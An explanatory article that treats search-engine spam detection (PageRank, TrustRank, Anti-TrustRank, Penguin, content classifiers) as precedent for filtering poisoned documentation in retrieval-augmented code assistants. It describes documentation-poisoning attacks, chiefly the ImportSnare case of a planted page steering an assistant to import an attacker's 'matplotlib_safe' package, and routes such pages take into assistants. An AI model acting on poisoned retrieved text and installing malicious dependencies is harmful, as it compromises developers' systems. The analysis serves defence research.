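# Web-spam detection and manual search penalties as precedent for filtering poisoned documentation read by code assistants

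## What are web spam and poisoned documentation, and how do code assistants come to read them?

Web spam consists of pages and links made to get pages a higher search ranking than they deserve. Search engines have fought it since the 1990s. Poisoned documentation is a newer, related problem in which an attacker places a page where a code assistant (a language-model tool that writes code or works on a codebase) will look it up, so that the assistant produces something the attacker wants.

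Suppose a developer asks an assistant for Python code that draws a chart. The assistant searches a collection of manuals, finds a page that recommends a package named "matplotlib_safe", and writes code that imports it. The name resembles matplotlib, the standard plotting library, but an attacker wrote the package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install code. When the developer runs the program, Python reports a missing module, and the developer installs it. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) staged this attack experimentally and succeeded more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib. The attacker could add documents to the collection but could not edit or delete existing ones, and did not know the developer's exact question. The paper attributes the attack's success to the model's trust in the text it retrieves and the developer's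 trust in the model.

### Web spam and its three forms

Search engines rank pages by relevance, usually the textual similarity between a page and the query, and by importance, a page's general standing, which they infer largely from links. In the standard definition, from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy*, spamming is any deliberate action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", considering the page's true value. When the paper was written, a major search engine's second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" came from a site with a few lines of dictionary definitions and thousands of pages that repeated the same content.

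Later surveys, such as *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012), sort web spam techniques into content spam, link spam and hiding.

Content spam manipulates a page's relevance score. In the classic scoring formula, TF-IDF, a word's weight is its share of the words on the page multiplied by its rarity across the collection. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the example of a 30-word page on which "apple" appears six times, in a collection where four of 40 documents contain the word. The share is 6/30 = 0.2 and the rarity is 40/4 = 10, so the score is 2. Adding "apple" fifteen more times would raise the score to 21/45 × 10, about 4.7, without telling a reader anything more.

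Link spam raises a page's apparent importance to a search engine. PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it, so spammers create the links themselves. They set up link farms, groups of pages that link to one another, or leave links in blog comments. Spammers were already using copied software documentation twenty years ago. In one technique, they published something useful, such as copies of Unix manual pages, waited for legitimate sites to link to it, and passed the resulting importance to a spam page through hidden links.

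Hiding keeps visitors and the search company's own editors from noticing the techniques that raise a page's rank, though it doesn't raise the rank by itself. A spammer can put white text on a white background, redirect the browser to another page as soon as the first one loads, or use cloaking, which means sending one document to the search engine's crawler and a different one to people.

Estimates of how much of the web was spam in those years varied with who counted and how. In two crawls from 2002 and 2003, human raters judged 6.9% and 8.1% of sampled pages to be spam. In a third sample, which counted whole sites, the figure was 18%. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina gave 10 to 15% of web content as a safe estimate.

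Search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing a site so that it ranks higher, overlaps with spam but is not the same thing. Some optimisers help authors write clear, well-structured pages, which benefits everyone. The test is whether a change improves the page or only its rank. Some optimisers used a looser test, counting as spam only attempts to rank for queries unrelated to the page's topic. Google puts more weight on purpose, defining spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google has stated explicitly since 15 May 2026 that this definition covers attempts to manipulate AI-written responses in Google Search.

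A poisoned page is one that an attacker places in an index to make a model produce what the attacker wants. That may be an unsafe dependency, as in the plotting case, or code with a security flaw the attacker has chosen, which *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) studies. A spammer wants a high rank to attract visitors, while the author of a poisoned page wants it to get text in front of a model.

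### From the developer's question to the generated code

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a model writes code with retrieved text placed in its prompt. Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into chunks, contiguous passages that can be retrieved separately. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, tested chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, not counting spaces. The retriever ranks these chunks, while a spam filter in the search-engine tradition usually scores whole pages or sites, so a filter that approves a long manual also approves every chunk in it.

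The next step is the query, which may not be in the developer's own words. In Context7, a documentation service that many code assistants can call, the assistant's model writes a new query from the developer's request, as Josh and Akar explain in *Context7 Without Context Bloat*.

The retriever then scores every chunk against the query. If C is the set of chunks, q the query and s(q, c) the score of chunk c, retrieval returns

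R(q, C, k) = the k chunks c in C with the highest s(q, c).

This is top-k retrieval, and systems differ mainly in how they compute s. Keyword retrieval counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, usually with a formula called BM25, which builds on TF-IDF. Embedding retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each chunk into vectors (lists of numbers), then measures how closely the vectors' directions match, so "draw a chart" can match a passage about plotting figures. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey by Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), also describes systems that match exact function names or follow the call structure of a codebase, and hybrids that combine several of these signals.

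If k is 3 and the four best chunks score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.40, the model receives the first three. If someone then adds a chunk that scores 0.80, it replaces the 0.74 chunk, which the model never sees. The new chunk only has to beat the third-best one. With k set at 10, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, it would only have to beat the tenth.

Many systems add a reranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the list. The retriever fetches a larger number of candidates, K, and the reranker keeps the best k:

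E = Rerank(q, R(q, C, K), k).

Context7 moved this step onto its own servers. Josh and Akar report that the documentation reaching the assistant shrank from about 9,700 tokens to 3,300 on average (a token is a word or part of one). Because fewer passages get through, a poisoned one is less likely to reach the model, but if it does, it makes up more of what the model reads.

Finally, the system puts the surviving chunks E into the prompt beside the query q, and the model writes the code y = LLM(q, E). The output depends on E as directly as on q, so an attacker can change the code by changing E, without modifying the model.

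The gains from retrieval are large enough that few developers would want to switch it off. On one benchmark of completing calls to a codebase's own functions, Wu and colleagues found that retrieval with the best chunking method raised the share of exactly correct completions from 34.1% to 46.2%. On a second benchmark, the share rose from 9.1% to 28.4%. Their models were small by current standards, at six to nine billion parameters, and retrieved code from the same project instead of outside manuals. Tao and colleagues point out that stronger models may have memorised the common libraries. Retrieval probably helps less with those.

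The pipeline above runs once per question, but current assistants search, read, write code, and search again if the code fails. In Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, one call to the search tool can issue up to eight searches, and a session allows 200 such calls by default, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. An attacker's page that isn't selected for the first query may be selected for a later one.

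### Four routes into the assistant

How much spam filtering stands between a page and the model depends on the route the page takes.

A prebuilt documentation index is the closest analogue to a search engine, and its operator has to police sources as a search engine does. Anyone can submit a repository or website to Context7, so the service computes a trust score for each source, checks submissions for prompt injection (text in a page that a model mistakes for an instruction), and removes duplicates (Shannon, *Quality and Safety in Context7*). Context7 does not inherit Google's spam decisions, but its trust score for a website uses the same kind of data as link analysis, counting the links and distinct domains that point to the site. Upstash, the company behind Context7, gives the example of a copy of the documentation for Next.js, a web framework. The copy is described as the most trustworthy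 Next.js documentation available, but the service labels its source reputation "Low", and the assistant's model picks the official version.

Live web search inherits the most from search engines' spam filtering. Claude Code's search tool sends the query to a search backend that Anthropic runs and gets back only titles and addresses. Any spam filtering in that backend affects which results appear. A separate tool then fetches the current version of the chosen page, subject to a safety check on its domain. Codex, OpenAI's assistant, by default reads results from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted. Daniel Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes an intermediate mode, added to Codex in June 2026, that runs queries live but lets the assistant open only addresses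 the server has approved.

A Google penalty lowers a site's ranking in Google's results or removes the site from them. This protects a code assistant only if the assistant's search backend draws on those results or independently demotes or removes the same site.

Code assistants can read material from public code repositories without going through a search engine. Teams that build their own index often copy in public repositories and datasets, assuming they are benign, so Gadey and colleagues model the attacker as an ordinary contributor to such a source. The poisoned material has no effect until someone ingests the source and a later query retrieves it, and by then no ranking system has examined where it came from.

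The last route is a file that the assistant fetches directly from a site. The best known is llms.txt, a short guide in Markdown (a plain-text format) that lists the pages a language model should read. Howard (2024), who proposed the format and revised the proposal in August 2026, writes in *The /llms.txt file, v2* that agents use these files most heavily for software documentation. An agent that opens one follows its links without any ranking step, so spam filtering applies only if a search engine led the agent to the site. Anyone who can publish at a path can provide a file for that path, including people who control one directory on a shared host such as GitHub Pages. The links may also lead to other sites. Howard's example, for a library called FastHTML, links to another project's repository for one reference and to a file on a public text-sharing service for a second.

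Machine-readable documentation also makes it harder to detect cloaking, the practice of showing crawlers one thing and people another. Search engines learned to suspect sites that do this. But Howard's proposal asks sites to publish a clean Markdown copy of their pages for agents, and Claude Code's fetching tool requests Markdown in preference to the ordinary web page. Because the two versions now normally differ, a reviewer looking for cloaking has to check whether they disagree in substance.

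### Two conditions for harm

A poisoned page does harm only if the system retrieves it and the model then acts on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In the notation above, a poisoned chunk p must belong to E, and the output y must contain what the attacker wanted. The chance of harm on a given query is the product

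P(p in E) × P(y does what p's author wants, given that p is in E).

An attack fails if the poisoned passage isn't retrieved or if it doesn't change the model's output. A passage that only restated the developer's question would probably rank well but change nothing in the code. A passage that would fool any model is harmless if it ranks eleventh and the assistant retrieves only the top 10. Measuring these steps separately also shows where a system is weak. When Gadey and colleagues tested 85 poisoned code samples, every one reached the top three results for its query, and between 80% and 93% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The failures all came at generation.

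To be retrieved, web spam and poisoned documentation both need an unearned place near the top of a ranked list, so a defence that denies it to one should in principle deny it to the other. But spam then has to persuade a person, who may notice the clumsy prose or the odd domain and leave. A poisoned page has to change what a model writes, and the developer usually sees only the resulting code. In Claude Code, even the main model seldom sees the page itself, because a smaller model reads the fetched text and passes on an answer.

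In the plotting case, a developer can still refuse to install the package, but this is a weak safeguard. Ye and colleagues assume that developers copy the suggested code and install whatever package the error message lists as missing, and an assistant with permission to run shell commands can run the installation itself.

The generation condition also removes some of a filter's best evidence. Much web spam can be recognized because it is useless, but a manual page that names one bad package can be accurate and helpful in every other line. Ye and colleagues report that their attack left the generated code working. Search-engine methods that look for unearned links or a suspicious source can still work on such a page, but methods that look for worthless text may not.

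### Counting a filter's mistakes

Every filter makes two kinds of error, and the literature on spam and the literature on poisoning report them in overlapping vocabularies. Take an invented index of 10,000 pages, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
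| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of poisoned pages that the filter lets through (10/100, or 10%). Some papers instead report recall, the share of poisoned pages that the filter catches (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of clean pages that the filter flags (198/9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged pages that are poisoned (90/288, or about 31%). A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall, as Ghiam and Nemaney Pour note in experiments on detecting cloaking.

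Precision depends heavily on how common bad pages are, and poisoned pages can be much rarer than spam. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pages in an index are bad, the low end of the old estimate for web spam, the same filter, with its 10% miss rate and 2% false-positive rate, would flag 900 bad pages and 180 clean ones. Its precision would rise to 83%. Ye and colleagues report that their attack can still succeed when only 0.01% of the collection is poisoned, or one page in 10,000. At that proportion, the filter would flag about 200 clean pages and have a 90% chance of catching the poisoned one. Its precision would fall below 0.5%, and a human reviewer would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

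AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad page as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two poisoned pages score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean pages score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned page scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

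A filter can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. Suppose a filter gives the 99 highest scores in the table's 10,000-page index to clean pages, perhaps oddly formatted manuals, and scores every poisoned page above all the other clean ones. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one poisoned page also flags those 99 clean pages.

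## How do search engines detect manipulated links?

Link analysis evaluates a page by which other pages link to it rather than by its content, so it could catch a poisoned manual whose text looks sound. Most methods build on PageRank, the score that link spammers try to inflate.

### PageRank and link farms

PageRank gives each page p a score r(p) that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it as

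r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of outgoing links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor α is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.4 and two outgoing links passes 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 to each page it links to. The formula describes a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, and r(p) is the share of time this reader spends on p. Because each score depends on others, a search engine starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

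Link farms exploit the last term, which gives every page a score of (1 − α)/N even if nobody links to it. A page can pass most of that score on through its links. If a spammer creates 100 pages with no incoming links, each linking to the same target, the target's score is 0.15/N + 100 × 0.85 × 0.15/N, which is 86 times the score of a page with no incoming links. The formula ignores page quality, so links count even from pages that take little effort to make. Spammers can also bring in score from outside the farm by leaving links in blog comments.

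PageRank did not resist link manipulation well, although people first thought it would because a small local change to the links has little effect on most scores. Becchetti and colleagues, in a paper in the workshop volume *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Davison, Najork and Converse, 2006), cite an earlier calculation over 100 million pages in which 11 of the 20 highest-scoring addresses were pornographic. All 11 seemed to have got there by the same kind of link manipulation.

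### TrustRank

TrustRank relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, which means that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. If a person confirms that a small set of sites is good, the sites linked from that set are probably good too, and the sites one link further away are also likely to be good, though with less certainty.

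The formula is PageRank with one change:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p).

If a person has approved n seed sites, d(p) is 1/n for each seed and 0 for every other page. The share that PageRank spreads across all pages goes only to the seeds, so a link farm that no seed links to, directly or indirectly, scores zero however many pages it has. α weakens trust with each link. Trust is also split among a page's outgoing links, on the reasoning that someone who lists five links has probably chosen them more carefully than someone who lists 500.

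Checking sites by hand is slow, so the seeds should be sites from which trust can reach many others. Gyöngyi and colleagues found candidates by running PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. They used AltaVista's August 2003 search index, which grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites, and took the 25,000 highest-scoring candidates. Many of these were spam, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a human-edited catalogue of websites. Dropping every site that no major web directory listed left about 7,900. Gyöngyi then examined the top 1,250 and kept 178. A seed had to be free of spam, and an identifiable body such as a government agency, university or company had to control its contents, which made it less likely to become spam later.

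To test the result, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the total score. The first band contained 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each band and discarded dead, empty and unclassifiable ones, which left 748, of which 135 were spam. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second band were spam, and the proportion peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth. When they re-sorted the sites by TrustRank into bands of the same sizes, the top five bands contained virtually no spam. Spam sites that PageRank had put in the second band fell by seven bands on average.

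TrustRank did much less for the rest of the list. With a cut-off just below the tenth band, 86% of the sampled sites above it were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and the cut-off excluded 45% of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero whether they were good or bad. This matters little to a search engine, which would rank such sites low anyway. But an index that used TrustRank to decide which sites to admit would exclude a new library's manual that had no incoming links, along with the spam.

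The experiment also depended on one person's judgement, because Gyöngyi classified both the seeds and the test sites after watching search-engine experts at work. The paper acknowledges the possible bias. A later paper, *Topical TrustRank*, found that the method favours larger communities on the web.

### A five-page example

Suppose the web has five pages. A links to B, B links to C, and C links back to A. S1 and S2 are a small link farm that link only to each other. The first two columns of scores below use α = 0.85 and these links. The last two show the scores if C also links to S1.

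| Page | PageRank | TrustRank, seed A | PageRank, C also links to S1 | TrustRank, seed A, C also links to S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| S1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| S2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

With the original links, PageRank can't distinguish the farm from the honest pages. Each page has one incoming link from a page with the same score, so each gets 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15/5 = 0.20. Under TrustRank, A receives 0.15 as the seed plus the score that returns to it around the cycle, so t(A) = 0.15 + 0.85³ × t(A), which gives t(A) ≈ 0.39. B gets 0.85 times A's score, and C gets 0.85 times B's. No path leads from A to the farm, so S1 and S2 score 0.

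One link from C to S1 undoes this. C now gives S1 half of the trust it passes on, about 0.066. S1 passes its score to S2, which passes it back, and because neither page links anywhere else, none of that trust returns to the original cycle. Each round trip keeps 0.85² = 0.7225 of it, so S1's score builds up to 0.066/(1 − 0.7225), or 0.24. The spam page S1 now has more trust than A, the only page that a person checked.

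The tiny graph exaggerates the damage, since on the real web C would link to many other pages and the farm would receive a smaller share. But the weakness also appears in the seven-page example that Gyöngyi and colleagues use to explain the algorithm, where a single link from a good page gives a bad page a score of 0.13, higher than the 0.12 of one good page.

Good pages can end up linking to bad ones in several ways. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards or attract links with honey pots, such as the copied Unix manuals. Farooq (2019) adds expired domains in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. When a site's registration lapses, a spammer can buy the name and benefit from links that other people made to the old site. Those people may never learn that their links now support the spammer's site.

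According to Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, Chen and colleagues found that many spam pages had many incoming links from good pages. Chen and colleagues' variant of TrustRank compares a site's incoming links on two dates and treats rapid growth as suspicious. It found a few more spam pages than TrustRank but did poorly on spam whose links stayed the same.

### Anti-TrustRank

Krishnan and Raj reasoned that if good pages seldom link to spam, a page that does is probably spam itself. Their Anti-Trust Rank algorithm starts from known spam pages, reverses every link, and runs the same calculation, so distrust passes from a spam page to the pages that link to it.

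In the five-page example, if C doesn't link to the farm, a seed at S1 divides all the distrust between S1 (0.54) and S2 (0.46). If C does link to it, the scores become 0.26 for C, 0.23 for S1, 0.22 for B, 0.19 for A and 0.10 for S2. C gets more distrust than S1, the known spam page, and all three honest pages get more than S2, even though A and B never linked to spam. Distrust enters the cycle through C's link and then circulates there, just as trust circulated in the farm. Anti-TrustRank therefore depends on the same assumption as TrustRank, but when the assumption fails, it assigns distrust to honest pages instead of trust to spam.

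Krishnan and Raj tested Anti-Trust Rank on a 2002 crawl of British sites with 18.5 million pages and about 300 million links. They could not check that many pages by hand, so they marked pages whose addresses contained words that almost always indicated spam, such as "casino" and "viagra". This marked 52,285 pages, or 0.28% of the collection. For seeds, they took the 40 marked pages with the highest PageRank and confirmed by hand that they were spam.

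Anti-TrustRank's list of most suspicious pages contained a larger share of marked spam than TrustRank's at every list length from 10 to 100,000 pages. Larger seed sets of 80 and 120 improved its results further. The spam it found also mattered more to a search engine, because its average PageRank was more than six times that of the spam TrustRank found.

The comparison favours Anti-TrustRank in two ways. TrustRank can identify good pages near its seeds with some confidence, but a low score may only mean that a page is far from any seed, as Krishnan and Raj point out. Also, the seeds and the test labels came from the same list of words. Pages in one farm often have similar names, so a method that finds a seed's neighbours is likely to find other pages with the listed words. Spam with ordinary names didn't count in the results.

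### Detecting abnormal link patterns

A detector can also look for a link farm's pattern of links without starting from pages already judged good or bad. An early test by Wu and Davison, which Ghiam and Nemaney Pour describe, counts the pages that both link to a given page and receive a link from it. A page with incoming links from C, D and E and outgoing links to B, C and D has an overlap of two. Wu and Davison flagged any page with an overlap of at least three, then added pages that linked to enough of those already flagged. In results for 200 queries, most of the pages they flagged were spam, though the method missed duplicate pages.

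S1 and S2 in the example would pass this test, because each has an overlap of only one. The test can also wrongly flag honest sites that link to one another heavily because they cover the same subject. Gyöngyi and colleagues write that it is hard to tell such a group from one whose owners are only trying to raise each other's rank. A later test by Tung and Adnan counted links between whole domains instead of single pages and caught more spam, but it too could flag honest sites.

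Becchetti and colleagues combined many weaker signals. They labelled 5,344 hosts (sites with their own host name) from the same British crawl by hand, 840 of them as spam, and measured how the links of spam and normal hosts differed. About 40% of the spam home pages had a number of incoming links within one narrow range, which suggests that software had built the farms to a template. The home page had the highest PageRank of any page on 77% of spam hosts, but on only 31% of normal hosts. A spammer who controls most of a site's incoming links can point them at the home page, whereas an ordinary site can't choose which of its pages becomes popular.

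Another useful measure was the number of different hosts that could reach a page within a few links. Links from thousands of pages are weak evidence of popularity if they all come from a handful of hosts. When PageRank was recalculated without the contribution of the nearest links, many spam pages lost much of their score.

A classifier that used only link counts and similar simple measures caught 73% to 74% of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the others. With all 163 measures, including TrustRank, it caught 80.4% and wrongly flagged 1.1%, or about 50 of the 4,504 hosts that weren't labelled as spam. The sample overrepresented highly ranked hosts and those with names typical of spam, so these figures are weak evidence of how the classifier would do on an ordinary selection of sites.

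According to the paper, link evidence should last longer than text evidence because a spammer can easily copy an entire legitimate website, change a few links, and pass any test of the text. Building and reorganising a link farm across several domains takes more resources. But some spam hosts have links that look normal, and the paper recommends using both kinds of evidence.

### Penguin and the choice between demoting and discounting

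Once a search engine has found a manipulated link, it can demote the site that benefits below where it would rank without the link, or it can simply ignore the link, and Google has tried both.

On 24 April 2012 Google announced a change, later named Penguin, that would lower the rankings of sites it believed were breaking its guidelines. According to the announcement, *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), a regular user might notice the effect on 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, a more heavily spammed language. Penguin covered more than links. One of the announcement's two examples was a page stuffed with keywords, and the other was a page of garbled text with outgoing links unrelated to its subject. Google kept the signals secret so that spammers couldn't work around them.

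According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*, early versions of Penguin affected a whole site. Google refreshed the list of affected sites only occasionally, so an owner who had cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh to recover. Almost two years passed between the October 2014 refresh and the next version.

That version arrived on 23 September 2016. It updated its data continuously and adjusted rankings based on spam signals without affecting the ranking of the whole site, according to *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi* (Illyes, 2016), the Vietnamese edition of Google's announcement. Gary Illyes, who worked on Google's search ranking team, later said that Penguin now managed to "devalue spam instead of demoting", as Schwartz reported in *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links*. Search Engine Roundtable gave the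 example of a site that might once have dropped ten pages in the results and would now drop perhaps one, because it had lost only the help of its bad links.

The difference matters because owners control the links on their own sites but not the links that other people point at them. Demotion deters owners from buying links better than discounting does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bought links. An owner who buys links gains 10 units of traffic if Google misses them and loses 20 if Google catches them and demotes the site. On average, the owner loses 14 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20), plus the price of the links. Under discounting, the owner gains 2 units on average and never loses more than the price of the links.

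But if a rival secretly buys the same links for that site, the innocent owner loses the same 14 units under demotion. Punishing sites for their incoming links lets anyone who can publish links attack a competitor. Under discounting, the rival gains nothing and may even help the site if some of the planted links escape detection. An owner who hired a careless marketing firm, or who inherited bad links with a domain, also loses only what those links had contributed.

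The change also reduced the need for the disavow file, in which site owners list incoming links they want Google to ignore. Under the old Penguin, an innocent owner had to find and report bad links to avoid a penalty. Illyes said this was less necessary after the change, though he still encouraged owners to use the file. Google could still treat sites that systematically try to spam more harshly, but it left that decision to its manual actions team. Human reviewers can consider who probably placed the links, which Google cannot tell from a score based on incoming links.

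When Google's systems discount a site's spammy links, the site permanently loses the ranking benefit of those links, and Google tells owners that making changes after such an update might not improve their ranking. Because there is no penalty to lift, the site can recover only by earning rank in other ways.

### Link-spam enforcement since 2022

In December 2022 Google began using SpamBrain, its AI-based spam-prevention system, to detect link spam, and trained it to recognise both sites that build spammy links and sites created to pass them on. Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain detected 50 times more link-spam sites than the previous link spam update. Google published no miss rate or false-positive rate with this figure, and some of the increase may reflect a growing number of spam sites.

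The Google Search Status Dashboard, Google's public list of ranking updates since November 2021, has only one entry up to August 2026 named "link spam update", from December 2022. Later spam entries, including those for March, June and August 2026, are named simply "spam update". The March update did not target link spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). Google didn't disclose which kinds of spam the June update targeted, according to PPC Land's *Google's June 2026 spam update is live* (2026).

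Google has kept acting against link spam, since its automated systems run constantly and the named updates mark only notable improvements to them. Another global spam update began on 24 September 2026. Schwartz (2026) warned in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that it might also harm sites that don't spam, although it targeted only those that do. The update finished in October, according to Schwartz (2026) in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*.

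## How do search engines classify pages by their content?

A search engine can analyze a page's text as soon as its crawler downloads the page, whereas link analysis doesn't work on a page that nobody links to. A content classifier measures properties of the page, such as its length or how repetitive it is, and compares them with those of pages that people have already labelled.

### Signs that software made the page

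Early detectors looked for signs that pages were mass-produced. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), the Microsoft researchers Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed that spam pages generated by software differ statistically from the rest of the web. They examined properties such as links, text and rate of change across large crawls, and found that the outliers were highly likely to be spam.

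Host names, the parts of web addresses that identify sites, are the clearest example of this reasoning. Spammers who need thousands of sites generate the names with a program, and these names tend to contain more dots, dashes and digits than names people choose. Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006) explain in *Content evaluation*, a patent application for methods of this kind, that the extra names cost little because the owner of a domain can direct every name within it to one machine. For example, belgium.sometravelagency.com and holland.sometravelagency.com look like separate sites but are on the same computer, so links to them look like endorsements of independent sites. A search engine can count how many host names lead to one machine, or divide the number of host names a page links to by the number of machines behind them. A page that links to 40 host names on two machines scores 20.

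If all of a site's pages have almost the same number of words, a program probably generated them from one template. But these signs can have innocent explanations. Manasse and colleagues mention online communities and personal-page hosts, which also put many host names on one machine. Documentation can show both signs, since a hosting service may give each project its own subdomain and a program may generate hundreds of reference pages from one template.

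The 2004 study used small samples of pages judged by people. According to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary, the researchers found 61 spam pages among 751 from one crawl and 37 among 535 from another. These samples are large enough to estimate how common spam was, to within about two percentage points for the larger one, but too small to measure what share of spam a rare sign, such as a strange host name, would catch.

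Fetterly, Manasse and Najork had reason to think that looking for statistical outliers would miss a lot of spam. While crawling 151 million pages every week for 11 weeks, they noticed that German pages were about nine times as likely as others to change completely between visits. Most of the effect came from a single operator with over a million pages under 116,654 host names at one address. The pages were grammatical German sentences stitched together at random, so the short extracts in search results looked normal. Most of the researchers' statistical tests would not have flagged the site, and they admitted in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005) that they had found it by chance and that the operator could easily have avoided the anomaly that exposed it.

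### Copied and near-copied text

The 2005 study therefore looked for the copying directly. Its program turned every run of five consecutive words on a page into a number, applied 84 different scrambling functions to these numbers, and kept the smallest result from each function. Pages that share most of their phrases will share most of their 84 values, so the program could find copies without comparing full texts. With the study's settings, it grouped two pages more than 95% of the time if they shared at least 96.5% of their phrases, and less than 5% of the time if they shared under 82.5%. Earlier studies using the same technique had found that about a third of all web pages were near-duplicates of pages in the other two thirds.

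After keeping one page from each group, Fetterly and colleagues looked for pages assembled from pieces of many others. They called a phrase popular if it appeared in the samples of at least five pages. On most of the German operator's pages, 50 to 80 of the 84 sampled phrases were popular. They then took the sites whose pages consistently contained many popular phrases and ranked them by page count. The German site came first, and the ranking also exposed a site that had copied more than half of each page from the Open Directory. But a weather site came second, because forecasts use a small vocabulary, and ordinary listings sites filled several other places in the top 15. The researchers acknowledged that the method doesn't separate legitimate reuse from abuse.

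Software manuals are full of legitimate reuse. Projects keep documentation for several versions, other sites mirror it, and tutorials repeat the same examples. A copy of a manual that differs from the original only in one package name would share nearly all of its phrases, so a test based on shared phrases would group the two pages together without indicating which was genuine.

### What the words on a page reveal

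For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that the crawler of MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine, had collected in August 2004. They inspected each page by hand, labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam, and measured how the share of spam changed with each property of the text.

| Property | Why spam might differ | What the sample showed |
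|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Stuffing a page with popular words makes it match more queries | Longer pages were more often spam, but the share stayed below half at almost every length |
| Words in the title | Some search engines give title words extra weight | Titles of 24 words or more were more likely than not to be spam, but only 1.2% of pages had them |
| Average word length | Run-together words such as "freemp3" match queries typed without spaces | Half the pages averaging eight letters were spam, and all those averaging ten |
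| Visible text as a share of the file | Pages meant only for search engines need little design | Spam became more common as the share rose |
| Compression ratio | Repeated text compresses well | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Share of words among the 200 most common | Words picked at random from a dictionary include few like "the" and "of" | Spam became more common as the share fell |

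A page's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size. When a passage occurs twice, a compression program stores the second copy as a short reference to the first. A typical page had a ratio of 2.1, so a ratio of 4 meant the page was unusually repetitive.

Neither compression nor word counts can detect text in which the words have ordinary frequencies but come in a senseless order. For this, Ntoulas and colleagues used a simple language model. They estimated the probability P of each sequence of three words (a trigram) as its share of all the trigrams in the collection, then scored a page with k trigrams as

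L = −(1/k) × Σ log P(trigram).

A page with two trigrams of probability 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000 would score (6.9 + 13.8)/2, or about 10.4, using natural logarithms. Rarer word sequences give higher scores. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale, probably because random text contains improbable sequences and repetitive text contains very common ones. A second version used the probability of each word given the words before it, as later perplexity filters do.

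Compression ratio was the best single property, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all the pages, compared with 13.8% if every page had been called clean. So the researchers combined the properties in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests whose thresholds a program chooses from labelled examples. They also trained sets of ten trees in two ways and combined the trees' votes. Bagging trains each tree on a different random sample of the pages, while boosting gives extra weight to pages that earlier trees got wrong.

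| Classifier | Spam caught, of 2,364 | Clean pages flagged, of 14,804 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 1,940 (82.1%) | 364 (2.5%) | 84.2% |
| Ten trees, bagging | 1,995 (84.4%) | 193 (1.3%) | 91.2% |
| Ten trees, boosting | 2,037 (86.2%) | 199 (1.3%) | 91.1% |

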